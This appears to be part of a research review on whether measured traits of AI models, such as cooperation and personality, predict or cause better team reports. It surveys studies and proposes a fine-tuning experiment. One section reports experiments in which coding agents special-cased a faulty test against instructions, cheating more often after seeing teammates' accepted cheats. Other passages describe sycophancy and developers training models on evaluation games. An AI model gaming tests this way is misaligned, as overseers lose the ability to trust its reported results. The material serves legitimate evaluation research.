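### Predicting single answers from traits

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested whether traits improve predictions about individual questions. For each AI model, they trained a separate program to predict which questions the model would answer correctly from ratings of how much each question demanded each of 18 capabilities. They then added ratings of the tendencies that would help or hurt on each question, such as ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions on subjects one knows nothing about.

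They scored the predictions with AUROC, the probability that the program gives a higher chance of success to a random question the model got right than to a random one it got wrong. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The first test used 360 questions, half of which had no answer in the accompanying text. For models with a neutral prompt, the average AUROC was 0.673 with capabilities alone, 0.689 with ultracrepidarianism added and 0.693 with all four traits. An improvement was likely on this test because a tendency to answer regardless matters when half the questions are unanswerable.

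The second test used 12 AI models, three traits and six existing benchmarks, including the LSAT and SAT, that nobody had designed around these traits. When the training data included questions from all six benchmarks, the traits added only 0.0015 to the AUROC, which could easily be chance (p = 0.38). When the program had to predict answers on a benchmark missing from its training data, the traits added 0.019 (p = 0.0068), so it ranked about two more of every hundred pairs of questions correctly. The predictions improved for 10 of the 12 models.

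That is a small gain in the situation where a forecast is most useful. The p-value probably overstates the evidence, because the 12 models come from only four families and all answered the same questions. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also held out questions and benchmarks, but not AI models. Each program learned from earlier answers by the model it was predicting, so the result can't show whether traits help predict a new model's performance. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* extends the method beyond the original four traits, which should make broader tests easier.

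### When a good predictor stops working

A relationship that holds across known model families may not hold in a new one. In Gevers and Daelemans's test, size and general benchmark scores predicted False Beliefs worse than the plain average did. Cooperation may be especially unstable, since it fell over time among OpenAI's small models but rose in Google's Flash line. A forecast that worked for earlier models therefore needs to be tested again on newer ones.

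Prediction also gets harder when the candidates are similar in ability. Suppose again that ability correlates 0.7 with both trait and outcome and is their only link. A buyer who shortlists models by benchmark score might halve the standard deviation of ability among those that remain. The correlation between trait and outcome then falls from 0.49 to 0.19, and the trait picks the better of two models 56% of the time instead of 66%. A study of models from tiny to large can therefore make a screening test look much more useful than it will be to someone choosing among the best few.

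Developers can also spoil an indicator by training on it. Suppose, in the same example, that a quarter of all models have special training that raises their game scores by two standard deviations but leaves their reports unchanged. The correlation between game score and report quality falls modestly, from 0.49 to 0.37, but the loss is proportionally larger for a buyer who accepts only models that score at least 1.5 standard deviations above the original average. Before the training, her models would write reports 0.95 standard deviations better than average. Afterwards, more than three-quarters of the models that pass are specially trained, and the advantage falls to 0.41 standard deviations.

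The cooperation games would be easy to train on, because the paper prints their prompts and payoffs. Testers could make this harder by keeping some games private and varying the payoffs, so that memorised answers no longer work. They would also need to keep comparing game scores with real reports, since a developer might train on the new games too.

### Wording the claim

The table pairs statements that predictive evidence could support with stronger ones that it couldn't.

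| A predictive result can support | It does not support |
|---|---|
| Among these 41 open models, those that took fewer tokens in O-Ring tended to write better reports, given the same controls. | Taking fewer tokens makes a team's reports better. |
| In families left out of the fit, adding game scores reduced the forecast error compared with size and benchmarks alone. | The games measure a disposition that is separate from general ability. |
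| A buyer can use the games to decide which models to try first. | A developer can improve teamwork by training a model on the games. |
| If an untested model of this kind scores high, expect better reports from it. | If a developer raises this model's score, expect its reports to improve. |
| The forecast worked for open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. | The forecast will work for closed frontier models. |

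Kumar and colleagues' results support the first statement on the left, but the others depend on the held-out test, which the team hasn't run. Verbs such as "improves", "drives" and "contributes to" belong on the right, even in a sentence that begins with "after controlling for". Researchers who want to make a causal claim can say so, so that reviewers know which assumptions to examine.

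## What would show that a trait causes better results?

A causal claim needs a comparison in which the trait changes while the rest of the model stays the same. Comparisons between different models can't provide one, but researchers can get closer by changing the trait inside a single model and comparing the two versions. Suppose that the quality of a report is a sum of three parts:

quality = everything else about the model + β × trait + chance

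β is the effect of the trait. Subtracting one version of the model from the other gives

difference in quality = β × change in trait + side effects of the change + chance

Everything else about the model, including abilities that no benchmark measures, is the same in both versions, so it cancels out. If a weak model's score rises from 0.50 to 0.53 and a strong model's from 0.80 to 0.83, the estimate is 0.03 in both cases, and the gap of 0.30 between the models doesn't affect it.

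Because the side effects don't cancel, researchers who want to learn β need a change that shifts the trait, leaves ability intact, and affects the outcome only through the trait. They also have to assign tasks to the two versions at random, or give both the same tasks, so that neither gets easier ones.

### A prompt that changed the games but hardly changed the reports

Kumar and colleagues made a similar comparison. In some conditions, they added a theory-of-mind prompt, which asks a model to consider what others are thinking. In the games, the prompt moved play 0.035 towards the group's best outcome, on the scale where 0 is that outcome and 1 is the Nash equilibrium. They also used a theory-of-mind prompt with the science teams.

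| Outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1 | Effect of the prompt | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +0.002 | −0.001 to 0.006 |
| Quality | −0.001 | −0.008 to 0.007 |
| Completeness | +0.023 | 0.009 to 0.038 |

The gain in completeness is about a sixth of one of the seven required sections. The teams also didn't detectably change how they worked together. Kumar and colleagues counted how often one team's files passed to another in 1,159 runs matched on every condition except the prompt. They found no significant change after correcting for the number of comparisons.

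These results suggest that a change can make a model play more cooperatively without improving its reports. A developer who adopted the prompt because of the game results would have gained almost nothing in accuracy or quality.

These results are weaker evidence against an effect of cooperation itself, because the prompt changed play by only 0.035, less than a fifth of the estimated gap of 0.196 between the Granite 4 and Gemma 4 families. If effects grow in proportion to the change in play, the upper ends of the intervals imply that a change as large as that gap could raise accuracy by 0.03, nearly half a standard deviation, and quality by 0.04.

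The prompt may also have missed the kind of cooperation that matters. The 0.035 is an average over six games. The game most consistently linked to better reports is O-Ring, in which players take tokens from a shared pool. Under its payoff rules, the players do best if all ten take 6 tokens. If everyone takes only 5, production is too low and nobody gets the reward. A model that was taking more than 6 tokens therefore moves towards the best outcome by taking fewer, and one that was taking less than 6 does so by taking more, so the average doesn't show whether the prompt reduced what models took.

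Restraint may also have had little chance to help in the science tasks. A typical run cost about 15 cents, while the shared budgets ranged from 50 cents to $10. Budget size had no credible effect on any of the three outcomes. If the money rarely ran short, an agent that spent less did little to help its colleagues. This also weakens the causal reading of the O-Ring result, since the most obvious way for restraint to improve a report was by leaving enough of the budget for others.

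Kumar and colleagues suggest another explanation, that models can answer questions about other people's beliefs but often fail to use this skill in a complex task. Nobody measured whether the prompt made the science agents more cooperative, so we can't tell whether it failed to change their behaviour or whether they did become more cooperative but this didn't improve their results.

### Why the prompt is a doubtful instrument

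An instrumental variable is something that changes the supposed cause, has no common cause with the outcome, and affects the outcome only through the supposed cause. Researchers can then estimate the causal effect by dividing the instrument's effect on the outcome by its effect on the cause. For the theory-of-mind prompt and completeness, this gives

0.023 / 0.035 = 0.66

Moving a model from the Nash equilibrium to the best outcome for the group would then add 0.66 to completeness, or more than four of the seven sections. The same calculation gives 0.06 for accuracy and −0.03 for quality. Such a large effect on completeness, with almost none on accuracy or quality, suggests that the prompt affected completeness in some way other than through the trait.

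The prompt might also affect results without changing cooperation. An agent that thinks about its readers might include a section they would expect, even if it is no more willing to share resources. The prompt might also make agents write more, or distract them from the data. Even a small side effect would make the estimate unreliable, because dividing by 0.035 multiplies the side effect by about 29. If the prompt added 0.01 to completeness without changing cooperation, the estimated effect of cooperation would be 0.29 too high.

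Kumar and colleagues sampled fewer conditions with the theory-of-mind prompt than without it, to save computing time. If the share of conditions with the prompt varied between models, the prompt's estimated effect could partly reflect differences between the models, because the regression on reports has no intercept for each model. Using the matched runs to compare reports as well as file transfers would largely solve this problem. The paper also doesn't print the prompt's wording, so readers can't judge what else the prompt might have changed.

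### Giving a model a personality

Stronger prompts can change behaviour much more. In *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025) told five models to respond as someone with a given personality. Each prompt listed adjectives for one of psychology's "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). To make a model less conscientious, for example, the prompt described it as extremely messy, lazy and careless. The researchers then gave the models a personality questionnaire, several safety benchmarks and MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

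A prompt for low agreeableness, low conscientiousness and high neuroticism cut scores on the everyday-morality part of the ETHICS benchmark by 26.4 points in GPT-4.1 and 22.0 points in Llama 3 70B, but lowered MMLU scores by less than 3 points in both. A prompt for medium agreeableness raised Llama 4's TruthfulQA score by 9.2 points and lowered its MMLU score by 0.9 points.

Safety scores can therefore change a lot while general knowledge barely changes. Fitz and colleagues see this as a challenge to *Safetywashing*, which argues that safety benchmarks mostly measure ability if they correlate with it. The result shows that something besides ability also affects the scores. But it doesn't explain why ordinary models differ from one another without such prompts, which is the question the correlations were meant to address.

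Some of the answers also follow almost directly from the prompts. The adjectives for low agreeableness include "immoral" and "dishonest", so a model that obeys the prompt should do badly on a test of morality. It may simply be playing a bad character as instructed, without having acquired a general disposition that would affect its other work.

Ability didn't always stay fixed either. Low conscientiousness lowered MMLU scores as well as safety scores. The size of the MMLU drop is unclear, because the paper's table puts it at 4 points compared with high conscientiousness, while a worked formula puts it at about 15. The model's weights didn't change, so it presumably still had the knowledge but used it carelessly. This is as much of a problem for a causal test as lost knowledge would be, because a careless model would also write worse reports. Fitz and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't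 fully combine the personality prompts with controls for capability.

### Does an induced trait reach behaviour?

A model may describe itself differently without acting differently. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 12 instruction-tuned models. It used one set of prompts to make models more agreeable and another to make them more self-regulated, and checked both their questionnaire answers and their behaviour.

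The researchers paired agreeableness with sycophancy. They asked a model to respond to a moral dilemma, then presented the dilemma again with a user's opposing opinion and recorded whether the model changed its answer. They paired self-regulation with risk-taking in a card game where players decide how many of 32 cards to turn over.

Han and colleagues then tried to predict from each score whether a model had received the personality prompt. An increase of one standard deviation in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds by between 37 and 81, depending on the style of prompt. For sycophancy, the multiplier was only between 0.95 and 1.38. Risk-taking gave no significant sign of the self-regulation prompt in any style. (The questionnaire analysis also included five other traits, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the contrast is very large.)

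A researcher who relied on the questionnaire would think she had made the models much more agreeable. If the models' work then didn't improve, she might wrongly conclude that agreeableness doesn't help.

The results of Fitz and colleagues don't necessarily conflict with this. In their tests, models prompted to be low in conscientiousness changed their answer 76% of the time when challenged, compared with 29% for models prompted to be high in it. Their prompts were extreme and included negative traits, whereas Han and colleagues pushed models that already described themselves as agreeable a little further in the same direction. One study also tested sycophancy with factual questions, and the other with dilemmas that have no right answer. Researchers therefore have to check whether a prompt changes behaviour for each prompt and task.

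Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, asked when self-reports do predict behaviour. They gave 11 models a more specific questionnaire, with questions such as whether the model intended to turn over cards carefully in a particular game. They varied settings such as the system prompt and calculated how well answers predicted behaviour within each model.

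| Behaviour | Correlation in one conversation | Correlation in separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about its own confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

When the researchers pooled all the single-conversation results for the first three behaviours, the correlation was 0.40, which is within the usual range for people. Big Five scores had correlations of at most 0.07 with the same behaviours. The negative figures for bias mean that models that stated a stronger intention to avoid bias gave more stereotyped answers.

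The link between the models' questionnaire answers and their sycophantic behaviour disappeared when the questionnaire and the task were in separate conversations. The answers stayed fairly consistent between the two set-ups (a correlation of 0.59), but the behaviour didn't (−0.02). Answering the questions had apparently influenced the behaviour that the answers were supposed to predict. Personality prompts made the answers more consistent in three-quarters of the model-task combinations, but didn't restore the link in any of the models that had lost it.

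Kocielnik and colleagues stress that even a stable link between what a model states and what it does is a correlation, because training may shape both. Their results mean that researchers running an experiment on cooperation should check the trait through behaviour. They should do so in a fresh conversation, because a check in the same conversation may become part of the treatment.

### Changing what agents see

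Researchers can also change a model's surroundings without changing the model. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents from six commercial models to test whether seeing a teammate cheat makes an agent cheat.

Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one test had the wrong expected answer, so correct code failed it. The instructions forbade writing special code to pass that test. An honest agent could submit code that failed the test or report the error in the test. Agents could also open a record of their teammates' submissions, each usually marked as accepted or rejected.

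In one experiment, Vaid planted different numbers of accepted cheats in the record, with 78 agents in each condition.

| Model | No cheat in the record | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% cheated | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Within each row, the weights and instructions are the same, so differences between models can't explain the increase. The experimenter also chose what the agents saw. This is stronger evidence than the best-known comparison in the paper, in which 94% of agents cheated after seeing an accepted cheat and 4% after seeing only honest work. Those figures appear to come from teams whose records contained their teammates' real submissions. Some problems may have been easier to cheat on, which would have made both an agent and its teammates more likely to cheat.

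The planted cheat could work in at least two ways, by showing that cheating is acceptable and by showing how to do it. Vaid separated these by keeping the code the same and changing the record about it. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when Vaid added a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate, so approval had an effect of its own. But 68% is still far above the 7% who cheated when working alone, so approval can't be the whole explanation. In another experiment, anonymous cheating code with no sign of approval raised cheating from 4 in 60 agents to 12 in 60.

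The effect also varied between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. An effect found in one model may be absent in another, so researchers need to repeat the experiment in several.

These experiments change what models are exposed to and measure their behaviour, so they don't test whether a stable trait improves results. But their method of changing one feature at a time and fixing the sample size and analysis in advance would suit such a test. They also show that a trait measured in isolation may carry over poorly to a team, since the model that cheated 7% of the time when working alone cheated almost every time after seeing one accepted cheat.

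### Other ways to change a trait

Each design below holds something different constant.

| Design | What stays the same | Main threat |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on examples of the trait | The starting weights | Training also changes ability or other traits |
| Steering, which adds a signal to the model's internal activity | The weights and the prompt | The signal carries other traits or makes the text worse |
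| Variants of the same weights | What the model learned in training | The variants differ in ability |
| Checkpoints saved during training | The developer and the architecture | Many abilities change along with the trait |
| Mixed teams with one member replaced | The other team members | The new member is more or less able |

Fine-tuning can produce a larger and more lasting change than a prompt. A good way to limit its side effects is to rewrite ordinary training examples so that only the trait changes. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) used instructions to rewrite replies with more empathy and reassurance while keeping the same facts, the same code and nearly the same length. The warmer models still became less reliable and more sycophantic. This loss of reliability would be a serious confounder in a study of whether warmth improves a team's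 work, so the researcher would have to test ability before and after training. She would also need a comparison model trained on the same examples without the added warmth, because any extra training can change a model.

Steering doesn't require retraining the model, and researchers can vary its strength. If the trait helps, a stronger signal should generally bring a larger gain until the text starts to deteriorate. A signal that encourages cooperation could also make a model more agreeable or more cautious, so researchers should measure those traits too.

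Variants of the same weights are easy to find but often unsuitable for testing a trait's effect. In the cooperation study, for example, thinking made some models much better at hard science questions without reliably changing how they played the games. Comparing a base model with its instruction-tuned version doesn't isolate a trait either. Han and colleagues found that the instruction-tuned versions of six models described themselves as more open and agreeable, but instruction tuning also teaches models to follow requests.

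Checkpoints are most useful if the trait changes sharply while ability changes slowly. If cooperation and report quality both rise steadily through training, comparing checkpoints has the same weakness as comparing models from different years.

Researchers can use mixed teams to test whether a cooperative agent helps its teammates. They could replace the agent that prepares the data and then look at the work of the agents that receive it. The replacement should be a modified copy of the original model, because a different model would have different abilities. A copy may still fit better or worse with its teammates for reasons unrelated to cooperation, such as the format of its messages.

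Task design can also help separate cooperation from ability. *More Capable, Less Cooperative* (2026) studied agents that could share information without losing anything themselves. The researchers automated the step in which agents fulfil requests, so they could distinguish agents that withheld information from those that were bad at the task. Step-by-step protocols helped the models that lacked competence, while a small bonus for sharing helped those that had been withholding information. A bonus changes an agent's incentives rather than its disposition, but the result shows which teams could benefit from more cooperation.

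### An experiment on cooperation

The link between O-Ring and completeness, which held up in both versions of the cooperation paper, is the best candidate for a causal test. The test would therefore change restraint with shared resources.

Researchers could take 12 models, one from each family in the study, and fine-tune each of them in three ways:

- The restrained arm learns from examples in which an agent takes what its own task needs from a shared supply and leaves the rest.
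- The greedy arm learns from the same situations, but the agent takes more than it needs.
- The comparison arm learns from texts of the same length and difficulty that involve no sharing.

The examples should come from settings unlike the games and the science tasks, so that the models don't just learn the test. If models in both the restrained and the greedy arms wrote worse reports than those in the comparison arm, the likely cause would be damage from this kind of training.

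The main outcome is the completeness of the report, which matches the original finding. Two AI judges can score it without knowing which arm the report came from. In the cooperation study, two judges' scores correlated 0.83 for completeness but only 0.59 for accuracy, so accuracy is better as a secondary outcome. The shared budget has to be tight, perhaps 80% of what the comparison teams usually spend. Some runs should also have ample money, because restraint should help less when money isn't scarce.

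Researchers would check the trait with new versions of O-Ring and with the spending records of the science teams. They would check ability with MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond, a coding test and IFEval, before and after training. They should also have a single agent do the whole science task with its own budget. If a restrained model writes better reports even when it works alone, training has probably improved something other than cooperation. Adjusting for scores measured after training wouldn't fix this, and it could remove part of a real effect if a score such as IFEval is a mediator.

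The unit of randomisation is the trained copy of a model. Two copies trained in the same way can behave differently by chance, and researchers can't measure that variation from one copy, however many reports it produces. They should therefore train three copies per arm from each model, randomly assigning seeds to arms. If each copy produces 100 reports on the same mix of datasets, the total is 12 × 3 × 3 × 100 = 10,800 runs, fewer than the 17,388 in the original study.

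To estimate the precision, suppose that completeness has a standard deviation of 0.25 between runs and 0.03 between copies trained in the same way, and that the true effect has a standard deviation of 0.05 between models. The standard error for the average difference between two arms is then

√([2 × (0.25²/100 + 0.03²)/3 + 0.05²] / 12) = 0.017

With 12 models, this gives a 95% margin of error of about 0.04. Ten times as many runs would barely reduce it, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from differences between models.

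When Kumar and colleagues estimated dispositions from the games alone, completeness was 0.214 lower for each additional standard deviation in how much models took in O-Ring. If this association across models is entirely causal, training models to take one standard deviation less should raise completeness by about 0.21, which is a large effect. Researchers should also decide in advance on the smallest gain that would matter, such as 0.07, which is half of one section.

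| Restraint in new games and team spending | Reports by a single agent | Reports by teams, compared with the comparison arm | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises by one standard deviation | No change | Gain of about 0.21 | The association is probably mostly causal |
| Rises by one standard deviation | No change | Gain of about 0.10 | Restraint helps, but less than the association suggests |
| Rises by one standard deviation | No change | Whole interval below 0.07 | The claim that restraint matters for completeness is refuted |
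| Rises by one standard deviation | Better | Better by a similar amount | Training improved something other than cooperation |
| No change | Any result | Any result | The experiment didn't test the claim |

The third row refutes the claim only for these models and tasks, and only if the ability scores stay the same. A positive result could still depend on something particular to the fine-tuning examples. Researchers could check this by producing the same change in restraint through steering, which would probably have different side effects. If the two methods gave similar gains, a shared side effect would be a less likely explanation.
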